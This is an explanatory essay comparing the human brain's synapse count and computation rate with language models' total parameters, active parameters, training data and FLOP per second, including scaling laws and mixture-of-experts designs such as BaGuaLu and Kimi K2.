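The brain, by contrast, may have room to spare. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* discusses an upper bound on the brain's storage of about 5 × 10^14 bits, from 10^14 synapses at 5 bits each. It also discusses Zheng and Meister's estimate that all human behaviour, including speech, typing and solving puzzles, amounts to about 10 bits per second. Someone who memorised 10 bits every second for 80 years would store 2.5 × 10^10 bits, a twenty-thousandth of the upper bound. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the 10-bit figure is contested and cites an estimate of 10^7 bits per second for the signals from one retina to the brain. Storing information at that rate would fill the same space in less than two years. Whether the brain has room to spare therefore depends on how much of what people see leaves a lasting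 trace, which nobody has measured.

One way to measure directly how many parameters a synapse is worth would be to see how large a trained network must be to do the job of a well-understood piece of nervous tissue. *Parameter vs Synapse?*, a discussion among people interested in AI forecasting, proposes the retina, which it says has about 10 billion synapses. The original question leaves open whether a synapse is worth more or less than a parameter, and the replies mention related comparisons but no measurement. Even a good result might not apply to the cortex, because genes determine much of the retina's wiring, while experience shapes the cortex far more.

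### Which synapses to count

A forecaster must also decide which parts of the brain the machine has to match. AI Impacts estimated that the neocortex has 1.4 × 10^14 synapses and the whole brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, so this choice alone can more than double the target.

The cerebellum adds little to the brain's synapse count, although it has roughly 70 billion neurons, about four-fifths of the brain's total. Its granule cells have about five incoming synapses each, or some 350 billion in total, and its 15 million or so Purkinje cells would add 3 trillion even at 200,000 synapses each. By this rough count, the cerebellum has only about 2 per cent as many synapses as the neocortex.

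Even the neocortex may be too large for a comparison with language models, because it also handles sight, touch and movement, which a text-only model does not need. Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the regions most closely associated with language, cover about three of the fifty or so areas into which anatomists traditionally divide the cortex. If their share of the synapses is proportional, they have 6 per cent, or about 8 trillion. This is within the range of recent estimates of parameter counts for the largest commercial models. It is probably too low a target, though, because a conversation also draws on memory, planning and knowledge of the physical world, which other regions supply.

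Young children have more synapses than adults. Peter Huttenlocher, a neurologist who counted synapses in post-mortem tissue in the 1970s, found that synaptic density in the frontal cortex peaked at the age of one to two, about 50 per cent above the adult average. This is far less than the tenfold difference that is sometimes claimed. The brain removes the extra synapses over many years. A toddler's cortex is also smaller than an adult's, so the difference in the total number of synapses is smaller than the difference in density.

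Similarly, engineers can often delete a large share of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but a network that starts out at the smaller size tends to learn less well. The child's synapse count is the better match for a model in training, and the adult's is the better match for a finished and compressed model. The two counts probably differ by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the factor of 20 in the exchange rate.

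### How training data substitutes for size

A parameter is useful only if training has set it to a good value, and that takes data. In 2022 DeepMind worked out how model size and data trade off by training more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on different amounts of text. The researchers recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent on average (to be exact, a geometric mean). They then fitted this formula:

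L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the added loss from having limited data. DeepMind's fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

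The penalties for too few parameters and too little data add together, so a larger model cannot reduce the data penalty. For a given amount of training compute, the best design shrinks both penalties together. DeepMind concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. People usually call a model compute-optimal if it was trained at that ratio.

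To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it answered 67.5 per cent of the questions correctly, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher. It also outperformed GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, both trained on far less text.

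The formula can also be applied to brain-sized models. The compute figures in the table follow the 6ND rule, and the last two models are hypothetical.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
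| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Brain-sized, little data | 100 trillion | 300 billion | 0.007 | 0.251 | 1.95 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Brain-sized, compute-optimal | 100 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 0.007 | 0.021 | 1.72 | 1.2 × 10^30 |

A model with 100 trillion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the number used for GPT-3, would predict text no better than a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the larger model would take 250 times as much compute.

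This is a rough estimate, because the formula was fitted to DeepMind's data and vocabulary rather than Meta's, and 100 trillion parameters is thousands of times more than in the models used to fit it. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and got different constants, under which a shortage of data hurts performance less. With their constants, the brain-sized model trained on little data would beat both Llama 3 8B and Chinchilla, but it would beat Chinchilla only slightly despite using about 300 times the compute.

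The calculation for a compute-optimal model is short. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model of 100 trillion parameters needs

20 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^15 tokens

and training it takes

6 × 10^14 × 2 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP

That is almost 4 million times the training compute of GPT-3, and probably out of reach before the 2030s. A million chips that each sustained 10^15 FLOP/s would take 38 years. Training would also require more than 130 times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3, and several times the roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text that Epoch AI estimated to exist in 2024.

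Because the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, training compute grows with the square of model size. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), an essay that assumes for the sake of argument that human-level AI requires only scale, considers models of 10 to 100 trillion parameters. A dense model at the lower end would take 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute needed at the upper end. The 20-fold uncertainty in how many parameters a synapse is worth becomes a 400-fold uncertainty in training compute, from about 10^29 FLOP for 28 trillion parameters to 4 × 10^31 for 590 trillion.

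### What people learn from

People learn from far less text than large language models do. Mordecki says a person encounters 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood, against about 10^13 words or tokens for a large language model. He gives no source, but 10^8 words over 20 years is about 14,000 a day, which is plausible. Reaching 10^9 would take 137,000 a day, or 15 hours of uninterrupted speech, so it is better seen as a ceiling. A compute-optimal model with 100 trillion parameters would need between 2 million and 20 million times as much text as a person encounters by adulthood.

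DeepMind's formula predicts that a brain-sized language model trained on only a billion words would have a loss of about 2.85, roughly what a model with 60 million parameters would reach on GPT-3's training text. Epoch AI's constants give much the same result. Yet people become fluent on a billion words or fewer. Either the brain learns in a way the formula does not describe, or words are a small part of what it learns from.

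Whether a person or a language model has had more data probably depends on the unit. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has received about 4 × 10^15 bits from one retina, at 10^7 bits per second. Llama 3's 7,000 gigabytes of training text come to about 6 × 10^13 bits. The person has therefore had about 75 times as much data as the model in raw bits, although the model has had at least 10,000 times as much in words. Neither unit is obviously right. Most of what the eye sends is repetitive, since the view usually changes slowly, and people born blind learn to speak and reason without any of it.

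### The dispute over parameter efficiency

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks artificial networks use their connections better than brains do. In 2023 he pointed out that language models had at most about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 contained far more knowledge than any one person has. He suggested that the method used to train artificial networks might therefore be a better learning algorithm than the brain's.

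Hinton's observation fits the evidence on storage, but the conclusion about learning goes too far. GPT-4 knows more than any person partly because it has read more than anyone could in thousands of lifetimes. It learns much less from each sentence than a child does. Hinton made a related point years earlier, that a person has about 10^14 synapses but lives for only a few billion seconds, which works out to tens of thousands of synapses for each second of experience. Compared with a language model, a brain has many connections and little experience, and each may be well suited to its situation.

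Jacob Cannell, who writes on AI forecasting, argues that the number of connections matters little in itself and that capability depends on total training compute. On this view, a small network trained for a long time can match a large one trained briefly. In 2022 he ranked animals and AI systems by training compute and found that the order roughly matched their apparent intelligence. His figures were about 10^17 operations for a honeybee, 2 × 10^21 for a cat, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 10^25 for a human.

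DeepMind's results partly support Cannell. Llama 3 8B has a ninth of Chinchilla's parameters and, by the formula, nearly the same loss for similar compute. But Gopher and Chinchilla also used similar compute and did not perform equally well, and the brain-sized model trained on little data wastes most of its compute. Cannell allows for this by assuming that a system's size is in reasonable proportion to its data. The ranking itself is weaker evidence, because nobody has a common scale of intelligence for bees and chatbots, and the figures for animals depend on guesses about how much computation a brain performs.

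Cannell's figure for a human is 120,000 times smaller than the 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP for a compute-optimal model of similar size. By the standards of language models, people stop learning far too early for the size of their brains. Some forecasters attribute this to lifespan, since a brain with that many synapses could keep improving for a very long time but the person would die first. If so, evolution may have added synapses because it could not lengthen people's lives, and developers who can train on more data have no reason to copy the brain's size.

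Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, also believes that 100 trillion parameters is far more than a human-level system needs. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge language models have, such as vocabulary, grammar and facts, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then store about 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, which is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He thinks the brain needs so many synapses because they compute as well as store. If a piece of knowledge is used in a thousand different calculations, it may take a thousand synapses to hold it.

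Cannell replied that compressing the brain's knowledge so tightly would save memory but mean that using the knowledge took more computation. Another objection was that Kim Peek, an American with an exceptional memory, reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost by heart, which would take up several gigabytes even in compressed form. This led Byrnes to raise his estimate, and he now prefers a limit of about 100 gigabytes. He has also conceded that a system may need much more capacity than it ends up using, because it has to keep track of many possibilities while it learns.

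At Morris and colleagues' 3.6 bits per parameter, 10 gigabytes would fit into 22 billion parameters and 100 gigabytes into 220 billion. Developers have had models of that size since about 2020, so if Byrnes is roughly right, storage stopped being the obstacle some time ago. He says so too, and thinks AI lacked the ability to work out how to do something it had not learned.

Others attribute the weaknesses of current models to their small size. They argue that someone born with a tenth of the usual brain tissue would probably have severe learning difficulties, so we should expect a model with a tenth of the brain's connections or fewer to generalise badly. But losing brain tissue doesn't always have such predictable effects. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children still learn to talk and go to school.

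Successive language models make a cleaner comparison, because training can improve while size stays the same. According to scores Meta published in 2024, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 69.7 per cent on MMLU. The Llama 3 of the same size, trained on more than seven times as much text, got 79.5 per cent. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 got 66.6 per cent, almost as much as the Llama 2 model nine times its size. Better training removed many weaknesses that a forecaster in 2023 might have blamed on size.

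Size matters more for remembering facts. Li fitted a line to open models' scores on obscure facts, and extending it to a perfect score gives a little under 60 trillion parameters. The line would have to flatten before then, since no score can exceed 100 per cent. A person has well over 100 trillion synapses but would presumably know very few of the answers. If a synapse were worth as much as a parameter on this test, people would outscore every model.

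The worth of a parameter varies even among open models. Judging by the sizes that Li's test predicted for them, Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model did about 40 times as well per parameter as Llama 4 Scout. These two are extreme cases, but both are language models that learned mainly from text, and they have far more in common with each other than either has with a brain.

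## Counting the parameters a model uses rather than those it stores

A dense model's parameter count is a good guide to how much computation it does for each token. A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its parameters unused for any given token. The models with the largest parameter counts, including the one that probably led Metaculus to resolve its question early, are mixtures of experts, so their advertised sizes measure the memory they fill rather than the computation they do per token.

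### How routing works

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part relates a token to the ones before it. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, and in large models it holds most of the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward part with many smaller ones, called experts.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 is a typical case. It has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). *MoRE* (2026), a paper on cheaper routers, lists its dimensions: 61 layers, with 384 experts in a layer and 8 active for each token. In such a layer, a token goes through these steps:

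1. The token arrives as a list of 7,168 numbers, which encode what the earlier layers have worked out about it.
2. The router has 7,168 weights for each expert. It multiplies these by the token's numbers and adds up the results, which gives every expert a score.
3. The router keeps the eight highest scores, drops the other 376, and scales the eight so that they add up to 1.
4. The eight selected experts process the token, while the rest do nothing.
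5. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its score, adds the eight results together and passes the sum on.

The next layer has its own experts and router, so a token can take a different route at every layer. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model. If an expert's output helped to predict the next token, training raises the score that the router gives this expert for similar tokens. The router tends to favour a few experts, because those that receive more tokens improve faster, and the router then sends them even more. Developers therefore add a correction that spreads the tokens more evenly.

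Despite the name, an "expert" doesn't have to specialize in a subject. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that their first few layers select experts by applying a fixed formula, with nothing learned, to the token's ID number.

Adding experts increases the total parameter count but barely changes the computation per token. Each of Kimi K2's experts has about 44 million parameters (three grids of 7,168 by 2,048 weights). Adding one to a layer also adds 7,168 weights to the router, and these are the only new weights that every token has to use. Doubling the number of experts throughout would add about a trillion parameters but raise the computation per token by only about half a per cent.

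The developers of A.X K2, a Korean government-backed model, raised the number of routed experts from 192 in the previous version to 256. This brought the total to 688 billion parameters, but they kept the active count at 33 billion (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

### Inside BaGuaLu

BaGuaLu takes the same idea much further. Ma and colleagues, who presented it in 2022, wanted to show that a Chinese supercomputer could train a model on the scale of the brain. The version with 174 trillion parameters has an odd shape. It has only 3 layers, where GPT-3 has 96, but each layer has 96,000 experts. An expert takes in 4,096 numbers, expands them to 73,728 and reduces them to 4,096 again, which requires two grids of weights:

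2 × 4,096 × 73,728 ≈ 604 million parameters per expert

604 million × 96,000 experts × 3 layers ≈ 173.9 trillion parameters

The router sends each token to one expert per layer. The three experts a token uses have 1.8 billion parameters between them, and the attention parts add about 0.2 billion, so each token uses about 2.0 billion parameters, or one in 87,000 of the model's total. By the 2N rule, that is 4 billion FLOP per token, compared with 350 billion for GPT-3. BaGuaLu's computation per token is much closer to that of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which had 1.5 billion parameters.

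The figure of 2.0 billion excludes the router. A router that scored all 96,000 experts in the usual way would need 4,096 weights per expert in each of three layers, or 1.2 billion in total, which would raise the active count to 3.2 billion. A router for only a few hundred experts would add almost nothing to the count.

Ma and colleagues measured how fast the supercomputer could train the 174-trillion-parameter model, but they did not show that the model learned anything. They published only one loss curve, which covers 500 training steps of a version with 1.93 trillion parameters. That is enough to show that the software works, but it is little evidence of what a finished model could do.

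Their dataset had 17.5 billion tokens, about a seventeenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. If the router spread one pass through that text evenly, each expert would see

17.5 billion / 96,000 ≈ 182,000 tokens

which is about the length of a long novel, and would have to set 604 million parameters from it. DeepMind's compute-optimal ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, and BaGuaLu's experts would get one token for every 3,300 parameters.

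Training compute must also be calculated from active parameters. For BaGuaLu, one pass through the dataset takes 6 × 2.0 billion active parameters × 17.5 billion tokens ≈ 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/1,500 of GPT-3's training compute. Using the total parameter count in the 6ND rule would wrongly give 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 58 times GPT-3's training compute.

### Comparing models by the arithmetic they do

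In 2021, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objected to this sort of comparison in charts of parameter growth, where two of Google's mixture-of-experts models stood out. He argued that a parameter can hardly contribute to an answer if it doesn't run. Perhaps 20 billion of the trillion or more parameters in such a model compute anything for a given input, whereas nearly all of GPT-3's 175 billion do. He proposed comparing models by their runtime FLOP, or plotting the training computation each parameter had received.

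GPT-3's training used 1.8 trillion FLOP per stored parameter, while BaGuaLu's would have used 1.2 million after one pass through its data. BaGuaLu would have been badly trained because it had so little text for its size, but sparse models don't have to be. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and learned from 33 trillion tokens. Its training used 6 trillion FLOP per stored parameter, over three times as much as GPT-3's.

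Branwen also suspected that dividing a network into experts encourages it to memorise things redundantly instead of forming general abstractions, though he called this more speculative. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, left mixtures of experts out of his reasoning about timelines for a similar reason. He compared them to using 100 mouse brains in place of one human brain. Another commenter extended the analogy by making one mouse an overworked manager who assigns each job to one or two of the other 99, which have to finish it at once without consulting anyone.

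The picture fits BaGuaLu, where a token passes through three experts in total. It fits Kimi K2 less well, because each token passes through hundreds of experts, eight at a time, and attention brings in information from other tokens between one set of eight and the next. Developers now use mixtures of experts for their largest open-weight models, so the same commenter's view that they were probably a distraction for the field looks wrong.

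Lookup tables separate stored parameters from computation even more completely. A service that recommends videos may keep a row of 100 trainable numbers for each user and each video. With a trillion rows, it would have 100 trillion parameters. To predict whether a user will like a video, the service reads only the rows that apply, which might be a few hundred, so adding rows to the table does not increase the arithmetic for that prediction. In 2021, engineers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and their collaborators presented Persia, a system for training recommenders with up to 100 trillion parameters. That number matches the usual synapse count about as well as BaGuaLu's does.

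Some language models now contain such tables too, so even their total parameter count depends on whether one includes the tables. In *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, Raschka lists DeepSeek V4.1-Flash at 552 billion parameters but notes that this leaves out another 196 billion in lookup tables. Tencent's Hy4-flash has 155.5 billion parameters in its main network and 63.5 billion in tables.

Parameter counts can also understate how much computation a model performs. An image-recognition network that applies the same 100 weights at 10,000 positions performs about 2 million FLOP. The 2N rule would give only 200, because it counts each weight once.

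Language models can reuse weights too, by running the same layers several times. Raschka notes that Inkling 2 Mini uses 3.4 billion distinct parameters for each token, but repeats its middle layers, so it uses weights 5.4 billion times. At two FLOP per use, that is about 10.8 billion FLOP per token, rather than the 6.8 billion you would estimate from the parameter count. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues presented a model with 3.5 billion parameters that can repeat its central layers many times before it produces a token. With the most repeats, each token took about as much computation as in an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

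### What the idle parameters contribute

A parameter still stores information when a model isn't using it, so comparing models by FLOP alone, which treats unused parameters as worthless, seems too harsh. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, has argued that parameter count is the right measure of how much a system can learn and store.

Li's test of obscure facts supports Newman, since scores rose fairly steadily with total parameters. So does DeepSeek's comparison of its own models. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, nearly as many as V4-Pro. It does worse than V4-Pro on tests of knowledge, which *DeepSeek-V4* attributes to its smaller size. On reasoning tasks its results are comparable if it is allowed to think for longer, although it still trails on the most difficult agent tasks. This fits the idea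 that knowledge depends on stored parameters and that a model can make up for weaker reasoning with more computation, but doesn't prove it, because V4-Pro has more total parameters and more active ones.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, varied the two separately. They defined the sparsity of a model as the share of its experts that a token does not use:

S = (E − K) / E

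where E is the number of experts and K the number selected. Kimi K2 selects 8 of 384, so its sparsity is 376/384, or 98 per cent. The researchers, most of them at Apple, then trained models of different sizes and sparsities within fixed budgets of training compute. Since a budget limits only the product of active parameters and tokens, a sparser model can have more total parameters, see more text, or both.

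The sparser models reached lower loss at every budget. As sparsity rose, the best total parameter count went up and the best active count went down. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in new training runs at five budgets, using a slightly different definition of sparsity. The inactive parameters must therefore help lower loss, because otherwise the models with fewer active parameters would have needed their extra training text just to match the denser models.

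That last inference is not watertight, since the extra text helps as well. Abnar and colleagues credit both effects, and they extended DeepMind's loss formula to describe them:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ)

The first four symbols mean what they did in DeepMind's version, so E is a loss here, not the number of experts, and N is the total parameter count. The term 1 − S is roughly the share of the model that is active. The other symbols are constants that the researchers estimate from their training runs. Because the last term contains both N and S, the value of an additional stored parameter depends on how sparse the model is, so no fixed ratio converts idle parameters into an equivalent number of active ones.

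Abnar and colleagues also found that sparsity helps only up to a point, because each compute budget has a best total model size. Past that size, a model has more parameters than its training can use. They illustrate their results with a budget of 10^20 FLOP, about half of what one pass through BaGuaLu's dataset would take, so there is good reason to suspect that BaGuaLu is too large for its training.

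Sparser models were also worse at reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss, but not on tests of world knowledge, common sense or language understanding. The researchers suspect that answering questions about a passage requires computation while answering, and sparser models do less of it. Consistent with this, writing out their reasoning step by step helped mixtures of experts more than it helped dense models with a similar number of active parameters. The experiments were small by commercial standards, and the researchers warn that the results may differ at larger scale.

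Sparsity may be a particular handicap when data is scarce. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit repeated data more than dense models do, fitting their training text at the expense of new text. Its models include a dense one with 1 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 1 billion active parameters and 8.5 billion in total. A brain-sized model would have to repeat its training text many times, so overfitting could be a serious problem for a forecast that relies on sparsity.

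### A dense equivalent for running costs

Parameters that a token doesn't use also cost money. A company that serves many users processes their tokens in batches, and the tokens in a batch go to different experts, so the chips may have to read most of the model from memory even though each token uses a small part of it.

A week after Erdil argued that frontier models had shrunk, Epoch AI published a follow-up for readers who wondered how he could infer a model's total size from its speed. It takes GPT-4 as an example, on unconfirmed reports that the model uses 2 of its 16 experts at a time, and asks how large a dense model would have to be to cost the same:

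| Cost | Dense model with the same cost |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 275 billion parameters |
| Reading from memory | 1.8 trillion |
| Number of layers to run in sequence | 400 billion |
| Moving data between chips | 635 billion |

When chips process a long prompt, or generate text slowly in large batches, arithmetic is the bottleneck and GPT-4 behaves like a dense model of 275 billion parameters. When they have to generate text quickly, memory and communication matter more. Epoch AI combines these by a weighted geometric mean, with half the weight on memory and a quarter each on layers and data movement, which gives about 950 billion parameters. Its general rule for fast generation with short texts is

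dense-equivalent size = total parameters × K^0.63 / E^0.44

Mixtral 8x22B, a French model with 140 billion parameters that uses 2 of 8 experts, comes out at about 90 billion.

The rule is useful for guessing a model's size from its price or speed, but it doesn't measure the model's knowledge or abilities. For BaGuaLu, which uses one expert out of 96,000, it gives about 1.1 trillion parameters, more than the 950 billion it gives for GPT-4. Nobody designed the rule for such a model, and the result is absurd as an estimate of ability.

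### Open-weight models in 2026

Developers of open-weight models usually publish both counts. The table lists recent examples, including the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models. The figures for FLOP per token come from the 2N rule.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | FLOP per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 208 billion | *Kimi K3* (2026) |
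| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 98 billion | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% | 110 billion | Raschka |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 64 billion | *Kimi K2* |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5.2% | 104 billion | Raschka |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 66 billion | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% | 110 billion | Raschka |
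| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% | 46 billion | *K2-Horizon* |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 26 billion | *DeepSeek-V4* |

The V4-Pro figures are for the preview DeepSeek released in April. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* notes that the model card for the August version gives 1.7 trillion total parameters.

The models rank differently by total parameters than by active parameters. Nemotron 3 Ultra has about half as many parameters as Kimi K2 but does over 70 per cent more arithmetic per token. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but about 60 per cent as many active ones. Extrapolating the decline in active parameters from GPT-3 to Kimi K3 would therefore give no date for reaching the brain.

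The active count can't be worked out from the number of experts alone. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters, half the true figure. The estimate probably came from the fact that Kimi K3 selects 16 of its 896 experts, since 16/896 of its 2.8 trillion parameters is exactly 50 billion.

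The dimensions on Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, explain the difference. They imply about 33 million parameters per expert, if each has the usual three weight matrices. Sixteen experts in each of 92 layers then total 49 billion parameters. The other 55 billion are in parts that every token uses, such as attention.

### Which count to set beside the synapses

A synapse count measures what the brain stores, so its natural counterpart is a model's total parameter count. Comparing BaGuaLu's 2 billion active parameters with the brain's 100 trillion synapses would instead understate the model's relative size, because most synapses are also idle at any given moment. The active count belongs in a comparison of the model's computation with the brain's operations per second.

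Mixture-of-experts models resemble the brain only loosely, though some people consider them the more brain-like design because much of the brain is idle at any moment. Distant brain regions can exchange signals while a person thinks about something, whereas the experts in one layer of a language model work on a token separately and only once.

BaGuaLu did match the brain in the number of parameters it stored, but nearly all of that capacity was unused. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold over 2,000 times as much information as its dataset contained, even if we generously assume that each token carried 16 bits.

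Training a sparse model of that size would still be a huge undertaking. One forecaster considers a model with 250 trillion parameters, in the middle of the range he assumes for the brain's synapses, with one in 32 active. From research on sparsity, he estimates that it would need about 350 training tokens per active parameter, far more than a dense model needs. With 7.8 trillion active parameters, that is 2.7 × 10^15 tokens, and the 6ND rule gives about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP. A dense model with 250 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 60 times as much computation. But even the sparse model would need nine times as much usable public text as Epoch AI estimates exists.

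## Setting an AI system's FLOP per second beside the brain's

An AI system's rate of computation is the arithmetic it does for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens it processes in a second:

FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

This section uses 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that this would be enough to do what the brain does.

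The formula leaves out attention. In the standard design, comparing a token with an earlier one and gathering information from it each take one multiplication and one addition for every number that represents the earlier token, and every layer repeats both. The extra arithmetic per token is therefore

4 × layers × width × context length

Width is how many numbers represent a token, and context length is how many tokens attention covers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a maximum context of 2,048 tokens, so attention takes up to 9.7 billion FLOP per token, less than 3 per cent of the 350 billion its weights require. In a model of the same shape, attention would take as much arithmetic as the weights at a context of 74,000 tokens, and more than 13 times as much at a million. Many newer models apply attention to only some of the earlier tokens, so this formula would overstate their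 arithmetic. The figures below assume short texts and ignore attention.

### Choosing a pace

A model's FLOP/s depends on how fast someone chooses to run it. For a comparison with a person, the natural speed is one at which the model does about as much work as a person would in the same time, but there is no agreed way to find that speed.

Speech gives a low figure of 4.4 tokens per second. People converse at a median of about 200 words a minute, according to *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, and a token is three-quarters of a word by OpenAI's rule of thumb. Reading, at an average of 238 words a minute, gives 5.3 tokens per second. Jacob Cannell gets a similar rate by dividing a person's experience into steps of about 200 milliseconds, each long enough for one word or one glance.

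People presumably think more than they say. Tom Davidson, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, assumed ten words per second, or 13 tokens, for everything a person writes, says and thinks, as a deliberate overestimate. The comparison below uses 15 tokens per second. This favors the AI system, because its FLOP/s would be less than a third as high at the speed of speech.

The clock speed of a chip is no guide to the pace. A modern accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, ticks about a billion times a second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times. People sometimes conclude that AI thinks millions of times faster. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* shows why this is wrong. A large matrix multiplication, the basic step in a language model, takes at least 100 microseconds if the chip is to run near its full speed. A model with 100 layers needs about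 200 of them in a row for each token:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

Developers have since exceeded that limit, and GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens per second in 2024. Repeating the calculation at 100 tokens per second therefore tests how much the results depend on the choice of 15.

### Four systems compared

| System | Total parameters | Against 10^14 synapses | FLOP/s at 15 tokens per second | Against 10^15 FLOP/s | Same, at 100 tokens per second |
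|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 570 times below | 5.3 × 10^12 | 190 times below | 29 times below |
| BaGuaLu | 174 trillion | 1.7 times above | 6.0 × 10^10 | 17,000 times below | 2,500 times below |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 60 times below | 1.5 × 10^12 | 680 times below | 100 times below |
| Dense model (hypothetical) | 100 trillion | level | 3.0 × 10^15 | 3 times above | 20 times above |

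BaGuaLu is just above the brain in parameter count but far below it in FLOP per second, because it uses only about 2 billion of its parameters for each token. This is true even at the faster pace, since BaGuaLu would have to process 250,000 tokens per second to reach 10^15 FLOP/s.

The two measures disagree because a brain and a model do different amounts of arithmetic for each connection they store. On the figures used here, the brain performs 10^15 / 10^14 = 10 FLOP per second for each synapse. A model performs

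2 × active share × tokens per second

for each parameter. A dense model at 15 tokens per second performs 30, so it always looks three times better by FLOP/s than by parameters. GPT-3 goes from 570 times below the brain to 190, and the hypothetical model from level to three times above. V4-Pro uses 3.1 per cent of its parameters per token and performs only 0.9 FLOP per second for each, so it looks eleven times worse by FLOP/s.

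Parameter count and FLOP/s put a model equally far from the brain if it uses a third of its parameters for each token at 15 tokens per second, or a twentieth at 100. Running the same layers several times has the opposite effect to using only some parameters, because the model does more arithmetic without storing more. The brain's ratio of FLOP/s to parameters is uncertain too. Steven Byrnes considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit for what human-level AI needs. Using that figure for the brain would make the FLOP/s gap ten times smaller for every model below the brain.

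V4-Pro is also a far better model than GPT-3, yet it performs less than a third as many FLOP/s at the same pace. Its developers trained it with about 30 times as much computation, which its running FLOP/s doesn't reflect. A low figure may mean that a system is weak or that its developers have made it efficient.

### What counts as one system

Many current models write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which raises the total FLOP per answer but does not change the FLOP per second. If V4-Pro reasons for 10,000 tokens, it performs about 10^15 FLOP, as much as the brain performs in one second on Carlsmith's figure. At 15 tokens per second the answer takes 11 minutes, and the brain would perform nearly 670 times as many FLOP in that time. Because a model's FLOP/s is the same whether it reasons for a minute or an hour, the total per finished task is the more useful number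 for reasoning models.

A single chain of reasoning can't easily match the brain's FLOP per second. Each token depends on the ones before it, and V4-Pro would have to write about 10,000 tokens per second. GPT-3 would need to write 2,900. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* makes the comparison in reverse, estimating that hardware with the brain's computing power could run the language models of its day at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second.

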